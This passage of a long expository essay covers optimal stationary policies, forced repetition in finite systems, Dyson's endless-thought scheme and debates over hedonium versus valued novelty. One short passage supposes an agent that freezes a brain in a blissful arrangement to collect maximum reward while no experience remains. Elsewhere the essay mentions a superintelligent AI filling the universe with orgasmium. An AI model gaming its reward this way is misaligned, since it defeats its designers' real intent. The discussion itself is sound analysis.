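$$\ln c + 0.95 \times 20 \ln\big(1.1(k-c)\big) = \ln c + 19\ln(k-c) + 19 \ln 1.1.$$

Consumption has a weight of 1 and saving has a weight of 19, so the investor should always consume one twentieth of the capital. Substituting this back gives 20 ln *k* plus a constant, as assumed. Capital grows by 4.5 per cent at each step, since 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045.

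*V* has no upper limit here, but at each step capital can grow by at most 10 per cent, so its logarithm rises by at most a fixed amount. Discounting reduces future value faster than this growth increases it, and unlike the wine drinker, the investor receives the promised value.

An investor who starts with 100 could instead keep capital constant by consuming 9.09 at every step. That plan is worth 44.1, while the growing plan is worth 48.9. Consumption in the growing plan starts at 5, overtakes that of the constant plan after 14 steps, and reaches 408 after 100.

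The return affects the growth rate but not the share consumed, which Hammond's lecture notes *EC9A0 Maths for Economists, Day 10* call remarkable. The share is also the same if returns vary independently at random. With a deadline, the share depends on the time left. The investor consumes 11.6 per cent when ten steps remain after the current one, and 5.03 per cent when a hundred remain.

Shim (2021), in *Optimality of a Linear Decision Rule in Discrete Time AK Model*, gave a formal proof that a linear decision rule is optimal for a wider family of concave rewards. Such a proof had been missing for models with separate time steps. The family includes the reward −1/*c*, which never rises above zero. Under this reward, the investor consumes about 7 per cent of capital each step, and capital still grows by 2.2 per cent. An agent's capital may therefore keep growing forever even when its reward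 has a ceiling.

The policy in the logarithmic example is stationary, but no state ever recurs. The investor's capital moves further from every earlier value at each step, whereas the stock in the chaotic economy had to keep returning close to earlier values. The capital stays constant only if γ is exactly 10/11. With γ = 0.9, it shrinks by 1 per cent a step, and again no state recurs.

The investor's state is always new only because the fortune keeps growing. At every step the investor consumes a twentieth of it and invests the rest, so if we recorded only these shares, we would see a fixed point.

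### What carries over to infinitely many states

David Blackwell proved in a 1970 paper that even with infinitely many states, some stationary policy is optimal if any optimal policy exists (abstract reproduced in Celebratio Mathematica).

According to *On Stationary Policies* (Orkin, 1974), this result covers *positive* problems, in which rewards are never negative and the agent adds them up without discounting. The states must be countable, meaning that we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Orkin extended the result to much larger sets of states, where for any given probability distribution of the starting state, some stationary policy is optimal with probability 1. The investor's problem is not positive, because a logarithm can be negative, but we could find the stationary policy directly.

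EverBetter Wine has no optimal policy, so Blackwell's result doesn't help. *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies* (Ornstein, 1969) covers such cases. If the states are countable, rewards are never negative, and the value that plans can approach is finite from every state, then some stationary policy gets within any chosen percentage of that value from every state at once. For the wine worth *n*/(*n* + 1), drinking it once it is at least 99 days old is a stationary policy that secures at least 99 per cent of that value, whatever the bottle's age at the start.

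The condition that the value be finite matters. Suppose the wine's worth doubles every day and is 2ⁿ on day *n*. Any plan to drink on a fixed day gets a finite amount. But a drinker who tosses a coin every morning and drinks on the first heads will drink on day *n* with probability 1/2ⁿ. Each day therefore adds 1 to the expected value, and the total is infinite. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* describes an example of this kind, and a worse one due to Ornstein. In Ornstein's example, a randomized plan has infinite expected reward from every starting state, but under any stationary policy without randomization, the expected reward from some starting state is almost zero.

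When a goal isn't a sum of rewards, an agent can need to base its choices on more than the current state. *Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) studies goals that depend on which kinds of event happen infinitely often. With infinitely many states, an optimal plan for such a goal may not exist, and if it does, it may need infinite memory. An agent that counts its steps and stores one extra bit can always get as close to the best result as it likes.

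### A closed machine must repeat

The counting step applies to any deterministic system with *N* possible states and no outside input, whatever its rewards. Within *N* steps the system must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats the same loop.

The agent's policy no longer has to be stationary, because the state now describes the whole system, including the agent's memory. An agent that breaks ties by the digits of π could avoid a loop only because we put no limit on its memory. To know which digit comes next, it has to remember its position in the digits, and that number grows forever.

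A hundred bits of memory can store only about twelve letters of ordinary text, but they have 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible states. At a billion steps a second, a computer with that much memory can run for about 40 trillion years before it must repeat a state. That is nearly 3,000 times the present age of the universe, and each extra bit doubles the time.

To run that long without repeating, the computer has to visit every state. A simple counter does this by adding 1 at each step. Most rules repeat much sooner. If we choose each state's successor at random, the first repeat comes after about √(π*N*/2) steps on average, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. For the 100-bit computer, that takes about 16 days.

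Under a reversible rule, by contrast, no two states lead to the same next state. A reversible system can't enter a loop from outside, because the state where it joined the loop would have two predecessors. It must therefore return to its starting state and repeat the same sequence of states. Under a randomly chosen reversible rule, the 100-bit computer takes about 20 trillion years on average to return to its starting state.

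Even if information from outside prevents a loop, some stretches of time will still repeat. Someone in the three-room cottage who decides every move by tossing a coin may never settle into a fixed pattern. But if we record the room once a minute, there are only 239 different ways to spend six minutes there. A day contains 240 such stretches, so at least two must be identical. The same argument applies to stretches of a hundred years in a much larger finite world, although the wait for a repeat is far longer.

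### Endless thought on a finite supply of energy

A civilization with finite memory would not have to repeat itself if it could keep enlarging that memory. The physicist Freeman Dyson looked for a way to do this in a universe that expands and cools forever. In *Time without end* (Dyson, 1979), he argued that life there could have infinitely many thoughts on a finite supply of energy.

Dyson assumed that a mind depends on its structure, not its material, so life could move into bodies suited to extreme cold. He also assumed that a copy of a living thing at half the temperature would have the same experiences at half the speed. It would use a quarter as much energy per second, so each thought would take half as much energy. If each successive thought takes half as much energy as the one before, infinitely many thoughts take only twice as much energy in total as the first.

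The difficulty is waste heat. When the temperature halves, the heat a mind produces falls to a quarter, but the most it can radiate into space falls to an eighth. Below some temperature, it produces heat faster than it can radiate it. Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the mind stops thinking for long periods while its radiator keeps working.

Suppose the temperature falls over time *t* in proportion to *t*⁻ᵖ, and the share of time spent awake falls at the same rate. The amount of thought and the energy used up to time *T* are then proportional to

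$$\int^T t^{-2p}\,dt \quad\text{and}\quad \int^T t^{-3p}\,dt.$$

The total amount of thought grows without limit if *p* is at most 1/2, and the total energy used stays finite if *p* is greater than 1/3. Dyson chose 3/8, which satisfies both conditions. The total amount of thought then grows as the fourth root of time, so it doubles each time the elapsed time increases sixteenfold. By his estimate, a society as complex as present humanity could continue forever on about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a few hours.

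Dyson saw that a mind could think forever without continuing to have new thoughts. He wrote that "to be immortal with a finite memory is highly unsatisfactory", because people would eventually have to erase the memory of their origins to make room for anything new. A fixed number of atoms can hold only a fixed amount of digital memory, so Dyson proposed storing information in continuously varying quantities, such as the angle between two stars. As the stars move apart, observers could measure this angle to more and more decimal places, and memory capacity would grow with the logarithm of time.

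This growth is very slow, but it could always provide enough states for the next thought to be new. If the memory gained one bit each time the universe doubled in age, the number of possible memories would also double, while the total amount of thought on Dyson's schedule would rise by only 19 per cent.

### Repeat or stop

Krauss and Starkman replied in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, after astronomers had found evidence that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. If a constant energy of empty space drives the acceleration, each observer is surrounded by a horizon and can never reach anything beyond it. Faint radiation from the horizon sets a minimum temperature of about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero.

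To run below this temperature, a mind would need a refrigerator, which uses more energy than it saves. The energy needed per thought therefore can't keep falling, and a finite supply of energy allows only finitely many thoughts. Erasing one bit at temperature *T* takes at least *k*ʙ*T* ln 2 of energy, where *k*ʙ is Boltzmann's constant. Converting the Sun's entire mass into energy would allow about 10¹⁰⁰ erasures at the minimum temperature.

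The accelerating expansion of the universe also means that the angle between two receding stars can't serve as memory forever. Within a little more than two trillion years, light from everything outside our local group of galaxy clusters will be stretched to wavelengths longer than the distance to the horizon, so nobody will be able to measure that angle.

A civilization might try to avoid using energy to erase memory. In principle, a computer that never erases anything can run on as little energy as we like if it runs slowly enough and stays in contact with its surroundings. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) discusses a proposal to simulate a new universe on such a computer while it drifts through emptier and emptier space. But Krauss and Starkman argue that a civilization can collect only a finite amount of matter, so its memory is finite too. Even if the computer ran forever, it could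 perform only finitely many different calculations. A reversible one would eventually return to its first state, and the simulated universe would start over.

Krauss and Starkman accept that such an existence might be possible, and mention nirvana, but they don't think it makes sense to call it life. Living things observe their surroundings and start new calculations, so they have to clear old memories, which uses energy. In their view, a finite civilization must eventually either stop or repeat itself, only reshuffling the same data.

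Some of their other arguments don't depend on acceleration. They calculate that matter and radiation thin out too quickly for any civilization to gather infinite energy. They also point out that hibernation requires an alarm clock, and every alarm clock eventually breaks. The minimum temperature is a more decisive objection than alarm clock failure, but it applies only if the energy of empty space stays constant.

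Later surveys of the debate mostly favour Krauss and Starkman. *The Beginning and the End* cites a 2004 text by Dyson for the conclusion that his scheme fails if the acceleration continues. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) stresses that the outcome depends on the nature of dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, and describes most possible futures as dead ends for life. Krauss and Starkman allow that information might be moved into a new universe through a wormhole or something similar, but consider this far more speculative.

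The horizon may also limit the number of states of everything within reach. In 1977 Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking proposed that a horizon of this kind has an entropy proportional to its area. Gibbons and Hawking's formula gives about 5 × 10¹²² bits for Krauss and Starkman's distance of 18 billion light years. Physicists still dispute whether this entropy counts all the states inside the horizon. A closed quantum system with a finite number of basic states need not return exactly to an earlier state either, but it comes arbitrarily close to it infinitely often.

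### How soon, and to what

In a deterministic world with finitely many states and no outside input, anything that runs forever must eventually repeat, whether or not it maximizes state rewards. An agent's values can affect only how soon it starts repeating and what it repeats.

The difference can be very large. Suppose an agent controls all 100 bits of the small computer and can flip at most one at each step. If it gives every state a reward and is patient enough, it goes to the best state and stays there. No state is more than 100 flips away, so at a billion steps a second it arrives within a ten-millionth of a second. Another agent with the same controls could follow a Gray code, a sequence that visits every combination once by flipping one bit at a time. It would enter a new state at every step for 40 trillion years. This policy is stationary too, since each combination determines which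 bit to flip next.

Forced repetition would also take too long to matter for most systems. Krauss and Starkman estimated that physics limits a civilization's survival to between 10⁵⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰ years. Even 10¹⁰⁰ years at a billion steps a second is only about 3 × 10¹¹⁶ steps, and a memory of 388 bits, less than 50 bytes, has more states than that. A computer a trillion times faster would need only 40 more bits to have enough states. A mind with more memory could run out of energy long before it ran out of states, so any earlier repetition would come from the rule it followed rather than a shortage of new states.

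## A universe devoted to one best experience

Some people would choose repetition long before a shortage of memory forced it on them. They would turn all available matter into whatever produces the most pleasure for the resources it uses, and keep it doing that for as long as the energy lasts. Contributors to the web forum LessWrong call this imagined material *orgasmium* or *utilitronium*. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) call it *hedonium* in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in Forethought's *Better Futures* series, and credit the word to the researcher Carl Shulman.

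### An experience takes time

The simplest prediction of the loop theorem was a fixed point, but a world that literally stays in one state may contain no pleasure. Suppose someone pauses a computer that is simulating a happy brain. The memory still holds the same numbers, but the calculation has stopped, and most people would say that the simulated person feels nothing until it starts again.

Theories of consciousness disagree about whether experience requires activity. Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004, ties consciousness to the effects that the parts of a system could have on one another. On this theory, a brain whose neurons were all silent but still able to fire might be conscious, so an unchanging state could contain an experience. Most other theories treat consciousness as a brain process that takes at least a fraction of a second.

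If a frozen brain has no experience, a designer has to be careful about what to reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward for every moment a brain has the physical arrangement that normally occurs at the height of bliss. If the agent can freeze the brain in that arrangement, its best strategy is to do so. It would then collect the maximum reward forever, even though the universe would contain no experience.

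To reward the experience itself, the designer has to include the last stretch of activity in the state, just as the diner's state had to include the previous meal. The best plan is then a loop, but it doesn't necessarily repeat the best experience. Suppose one experience takes ten steps and is worth 50, and another takes two steps and is worth 12. A person who could have only one of them should choose the longer. An agent that repeats one forever averages 5 per step with the longer and 6 with the shorter, so it repeats the shorter. If the brain needs one extra step to return to its starting condition after each run, the averages become 50/11, or about 4.5, and 12/3 = 4, so the agent repeats the longer experience instead.

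An experience that changes over time, such as hearing a symphony, needs a loop at least as long as the experience. A steady feeling might need a much shorter loop, because the activity behind it could repeat many times while the feeling stayed the same.

In an exact loop, the mind's memory also returns to its starting point. Each time the symphony begins, the listener doesn't remember hearing it before, so nobody in such a universe is ever bored. Anyone who thinks the repetition makes the universe worse needs a reason other than boredom.

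### The case for accepting it

A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to collapse into orgasmium once we had met our other utilitarian obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. In *All of Utilitarian's Comments + Replies*, the LessWrong user Utilitarian says their preferred outcome is converting the universe to utilitronium that produces real pleasure.

This view combines hedonism, which holds that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse, with the premise that the value of a future is its total pleasure minus its total pain. On this view, each run of the best experience is good for whoever has it, and no less good because of earlier runs. A planner who gave up some of these runs for variety would make someone's experience worse to improve a pattern that nobody experiences.

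If a torturer put a prisoner through the same hour of agony a thousand times, wiping the prisoner's memory after each, almost everyone would consider this far worse than one such hour. Few would say that the later hours mattered less because they were the same. A hedonist can fairly ask why repeated hours of joy should matter less.

An opponent could answer that goods and bads add up in different ways. Forethought discusses views that total the goods and the bads separately and apply a separate function to each total before combining them. Someone might hold that repeated joys level off in value while repeated agonies don't. That position is consistent, but its supporters have to explain why joys and agonies differ, and wanting to avoid hedonium is a weak explanation.

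The hedonist also has to assume that two exactly similar experiences count twice. If they counted only once, repeating the best experience would add no value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2006 that duplicates count. In a large enough universe, every possible experience probably occurs somewhere already, so if duplicates added nothing, we could neither create new joy nor prevent suffering. Utilitarian reaches a similar view from the principle that each person counts for one, so it doesn't matter which collection of atoms has an experience.

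A rule that duplicates don't count would not produce much variety, because a planner could satisfy it by making each copy differ in some trivial detail, such as the timing of one nerve impulse.

Hedonists need not think that these premises are facts about the universe. Utilitarian doubts that it means anything to call utilitarianism true, and just wants it carried out. Some people who care about happiness also don't favor hedonium, because they want to maximize happy lives rather than pleasure. Today more pleasure usually means more happy lives, but advanced technology might produce pleasure without anything that resembles a life.

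### Novelty for whom?

Yudkowsky rejects the proposal because humans value novelty for its own sake. Arbital's *Complexity of value* makes the related point that happiness and freedom are separate goods, although each tends to bring the other in everyday life. An agent that cares only about happiness doesn't need to preserve freedom, even as a means to happiness. Its best outcome is many brains set to maximum happiness.

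People seem to want more than pleasant feelings. Many would rather make a few real scientific discoveries than falsely believe they had made many. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, and he expected most people to refuse to plug in for life. But the machine could offer very varied experiences, so a refusal shows that people value contact with reality or doing things themselves, not that they object to repetition.

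A defender of orgasmium on LessWrong compares refusing it to a dying patient's refusing antibiotics to keep her body natural, and considers the wish for something beyond pleasure a bias that we should overcome. Yudkowsky's position depends on the premise that people would still value novelty after thinking the matter through, and that this is what makes a future good. One commenter under his essay described people who happily play the same racing game thousands of times. Another replied that such players notice new details each time, and that playing against friends adds much complexity.

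The premise also has to specify who an experience must be new to. A child who learns to read makes a real discovery, even though billions of people have made it before. If novelty matters only within each life, a planner could design one wonderful life full of surprises and give it to everyone who ever lives. Each person would keep learning until they died, but they would all learn the same things.

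Valuing novelty rules this out only if novelty is judged across the whole civilization or universe, so that an idea counts as new only when nobody has had it before. The planner is then like the composer who never wants to repeat a piece, and can create no more value from novelty once someone has had every distinguishable idea.

### Wholes that are worth more than their parts

Other philosophers rejected the hedonist's method of adding up pleasures without making novelty a separate good. The English philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that the value of a whole need not equal the total value of its parts. The nineteenth-century German philosopher Franz Brentano applied a similar idea to order. He thought a process that leads from bad to good is better than its reverse, even if both contain the same amounts of good and bad.

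The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm, who developed Brentano's ideas, set out a companion principle for variety. Other things being equal, two different goods make a better whole than two similar ones. Suppose that looking at a painting, looking at another just like it and hearing a piece of music are equally valuable on their own. By this principle, looking at one painting and then hearing the music makes a better whole than looking at both paintings.

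The best reason to accept these principles is that they seem right even when we hold the feelings constant. If two afternoons were equally pleasant, we might still think the one with both art and music contained something extra. A hedonist will suspect that we have imagined the varied afternoon as more pleasant without realizing it.

Neither principle prevents a loop. An agent that gets a bonus whenever one good follows a different one can alternate between painting and music forever and collect the bonus every time. Extending the bonus to larger groups of goods makes the loop longer, as a longer memory did for the diner.

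Improvement looks more promising, because a world that always gets better can never return to an earlier state. If there is a highest possible quality, though, the improvements must eventually become very small. Suppose the best a moment can be is 10, and a planner makes successive moments worth 9, 9.5, 9.75 and so on, halving the shortfall each time. Improving forever then loses only 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 points in total compared with a constant 10. But after fifty steps, each improvement is smaller than a million-billionth of a point, and nobody could tell this future from a constant one.

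If only noticeable improvements count, the world can improve only a finite number of times before it has to stay level or fall. A planner who rewards rises and ignores falls would make the world collapse so that it could climb again, like the agent on the staircase.

### The shape of a life

The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1991 that the value of a person's life isn't the sum of how well off they are at each moment. He compared two lives with the same total. In one, a deprived childhood and years of struggle lead to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. In the other, a blissful childhood and early triumphs give way to disasters and a miserable old age. Most people think the first life is better.

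A simple bonus for improvement would explain that judgement, but Velleman thought that how the events in a life relate to each other matters more than whether well-being rises. Suppose someone has ten unhappy years of marriage followed by many happy years. They might divorce and find happiness with someone else, or they might learn from the bad years and repair the marriage. Their momentary happiness could follow the same course either way, yet the second life may be better because the bad years contributed to the good ones. Later events can change the meaning of earlier ones without changing how they felt at the time.

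If Velleman is right, the loop argument would repeat the best life instead of the best moment, and each repetition would last eighty years, or perhaps eighty thousand, instead of a fraction of a second. His view concerns how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and it doesn't imply that a life gets worse because someone else lives one just like it. A planner who accepted this view and added up the value of lives would still have a reason to find the life with the best story and give it to as many people as possible.

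Velleman thought that a cow can be well or badly off at a moment, but that its moments don't add up to anything good for the cow because it can't care about its life as a whole. A hedonium mind, which exists only to feel a few seconds of bliss, is presumably even less able to care about its future. On his view, repeating the experience would then produce many good moments without making any life go better.

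Someone who objects to endless copies of the best life must also assume that the variety of lives in a universe adds value beyond the value of each life.

### What people choose when they see the sequence

Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, tested whether people value a sequence at the sum of the values of its parts. They found that people don't when they know they are choosing between whole sequences. In that case, people also stop preferring to have good things as early as possible.

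An example that Loewenstein and Prelec had used two years earlier shows how the assumption can fail. When they offered a free dinner, 86 per cent of people chose a fancy French restaurant over a local Greek one. Of those who preferred French, 80 per cent wanted the dinner in one month rather than two. But when the same people were to have both dinners, 57 per cent chose the Greek dinner first and the French one a month later.

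Suppose the dinners are worth *F* and *G*, with *F* greater than *G*, and that a dinner counts with weight *w*₁ after one month and *w*₂ after two. Anyone who wants the French dinner sooner must have *w*₁ greater than *w*₂. With both dinners on offer, the advantage of having the French one first is

$$(w_1F+w_2G)-(w_1G+w_2F)=(w_1-w_2)(F-G),$$

which is then positive. A person who adds up the dinners should therefore put the French one first in both cases. At least 37 per cent of those who preferred French didn't, since 80 and 57 per cent of a group must overlap by that much.

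People treat wages in a similar way. In 1991 George Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman found that 83 per cent preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. Both salaries pay the same total if they change by $1,000 a year. But at 5 per cent interest, someone with the falling salary could save the extra early pay, match the other person's spending every year, and have about $1,080 left at the end.

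These choices are hard to interpret as evidence about value. Someone who saves the French dinner for last can look forward to it for an extra month and avoids the disappointment of following it with a plainer meal. A hedonist can count these feelings like any others. People may also like a rising salary because it signals success, or because they don't trust themselves to save. Some researchers doubt that people want payments to rise over time when the money doesn't come from wages or another stated source.

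The wish for a good ending can also lead people to choose more pain. In 1993 Daniel Kahneman and colleagues had 32 people hold one hand in water at 14 °C for a minute. They held the other hand in water at the same temperature for a minute, then kept it there for another half minute while the water warmed by one degree. The longer session included all the discomfort of the shorter one plus more, but 22 people chose to repeat it. A hedonist can reasonably say that their memory misled them. Velleman's supporters can reply that 90 seconds in cold water has little in common with the story of a life.

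If a good life is one in which people get what they want, the experiments are direct evidence that order matters, but for a hedonist they show only what people want. The participants also remember the past and look forward to the future, which a mind in a short loop can't do beyond the length of one round.

### Complex values and a simple future

In 2010 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on decision theory, argued that complicated values can still lead to a uniform universe, contrary to what many people who reject hedonism assume. He imagined an alien with all the values of a typical human, plus a desire that outweighs them all, to fill the universe with orgasmium, matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. While it can't fill the universe, the alien lives much as we do. If it builds a superintelligent AI that shares its values, the AI will fill the universe with orgasmium.

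We might resemble the alien more than we realize. We value friendship, art, play and many other things, but a galaxy's resources may easily satisfy most of these values. We would then use the rest of the universe for whichever values can always be satisfied further.

Suppose a planner has 100 values and 20 billion galaxies, Forethought's figure for the number that a civilization starting from Earth could affect. For each of 99 values, devoting *x* galaxies to it is worth 1,000 ln *x*. The remaining value is bliss, worth 1 per galaxy. The planner should add galaxies to each of the 99 values until one more galaxy would add only 1, which happens at *x* = 1,000. Those values therefore get 99,000 galaxies in total, even if the universe were twice as large, and bliss gets the other 99.9995 per cent of the 20 billion.

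Dai noted that the argument assumes our values add up. If they multiply, a value that is easy to satisfy can still affect how we use everything else. Suppose the worth of a future is

$$(\text{resources for variety})^{0.01}\times(\text{resources for bliss})^{0.99}.$$

The planner should then devote 1 per cent of the universe to variety, however large the universe is, and a future with no variety is worth nothing.

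The value that can always use more resources could also be the wish for new music or new knowledge rather than pleasure, in which case most of the universe would go to composers or scientists. Dai was unsure whether only a few human values work this way, and if so, which ones.

Commenters on his essay raised a different objection, that even a simple goal has complicated results. Programs that play Go well are complicated even though the rules for winning are short. An agent that wanted to fill the universe with orgasmium would have to cross the space between galaxies, collect the energy of stars, and overcome any rival civilizations it met.

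All of that is machinery, which the agent would skip if it had a button that turned everything into stable orgasmium at once. Once it had converted the last galaxy, it would need most of the machinery only for repairs, which could follow a fixed schedule. People who want a varied future generally want varied lives, and a complicated fleet of unconscious spacecraft doesn't provide them, even if it has to keep inventing new techniques for a billion years.

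The commenters also disagreed about what "simple" means. Some used *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. By this measure, the best outcome for a simple goal is also simple if the possible outcomes form a finite list that is easy to generate, because a short program can go through the list and select the outcome with the highest score. But a short program can also print the digits of π forever without falling into a repeating cycle. A universe with a short description could therefore be full of change, and the length of the description doesn't tell us whether its future loops.

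### One arrangement, copied everywhere

*No Easy Eutopia* reaches a conclusion much like that of the loop theorem, but for space as well as time. It considers *linear* views, on which each large enough region of the universe adds its own value, whatever happens in the others. The best use of resources in one region is then also the best in every similar region. Forethought concludes that, barring an unlikely exact tie, one arrangement must be the most efficient, and that the best possible future contains as many copies of it as possible.

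The conclusion doesn't specify the size of the arrangement. It could be a brief experience of bliss in a computer the size of a sugar cube, or a whole planet with a history that spans an epoch. Each copy of the planet could contain billions of different people, none of whom would notice the repetition. On a linear view, nothing is lost if all the planets have the same history.

A limit on value doesn't necessarily change this. Suppose the most pleasant experience gives 10 units of pleasure per unit of resources and another gives 8. If the worth of a future is the square root of all the pleasure in it, extra pleasure matters less and less, but the planner should still put everything into the better experience. The case for variety requires diminishing returns to each kind of experience separately. If the worth is

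$$10\sqrt{a}+8\sqrt{b},$$

where *a* and *b* are the shares for the two kinds, the planner should spend 61 per cent on the better one and 39 per cent on the other.

A hedonist who chooses variety gives up more pleasure the further the best experience exceeds the others. If the second best is half as good, dividing resources equally between the two reduces total pleasure by a quarter. If thousands of very different experiences come within a millionth of the best, variety sacrifices almost no pleasure, and even a slight preference for it would be enough to justify it.

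Forethought expects the very best experiences to be much better than the next best. It cites a survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. It also quotes Dostoevsky, who wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic attacks. Taken literally, that would make each of those seconds worth tens of millions of ordinary ones, and Forethought doubts that he would really have made the trade. The survey compares two moments in each respondent's past, so it is weak evidence about how many equally good experiences an advanced civilization could invent.

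Forethought says that a future of identical, highly optimized lives would lose almost all value if diversity matters. But if only conscious experience matters, a universe of rich and varied human lives might waste resources that could have supported far more bliss. Forethought doesn't claim that hedonium is the right answer.

Forethought also considers the possibility that value is a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six of them, the average is 0.78 but the product is 0.021. Hedonium would score as high as possible on happiness and close to zero on diversity, so on this view it would be nearly worthless. A universe of diverse but unfree beings could also be nearly worthless, because it would score low on autonomy.

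A hedonist and a lover of variety may agree about almost everything in ordinary life, since most pleasant lives today are varied. Their goals lead to very different outcomes only when someone has the power to pursue one of them to the limit. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term *value fragility* for the general claim that if two sets of values differ slightly, a future intensely optimized for one will be worth little by the standards of the other. He thinks the claim needs to be examined more carefully than it has been, including how intense the optimization has to be.

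Carlsmith also warns that the usual example, the paperclip maximizer, makes such futures seem boring because it fills the universe with copies of one thing. A future of endlessly changing static would avoid repetition but still be worthless by human standards. Yudkowsky's side must therefore want variety among things that are worth having.

The example also assumes that the agent can always use more resources. If one galaxy of diverse civilizations would almost fully satisfy the lover of variety, the hedonist could leave that galaxy alone and turn the rest into hedonium, giving up one galaxy in 20 billion. If both want every galaxy, they can't make this bargain, and each will see whatever the other gets as almost entirely wasted.
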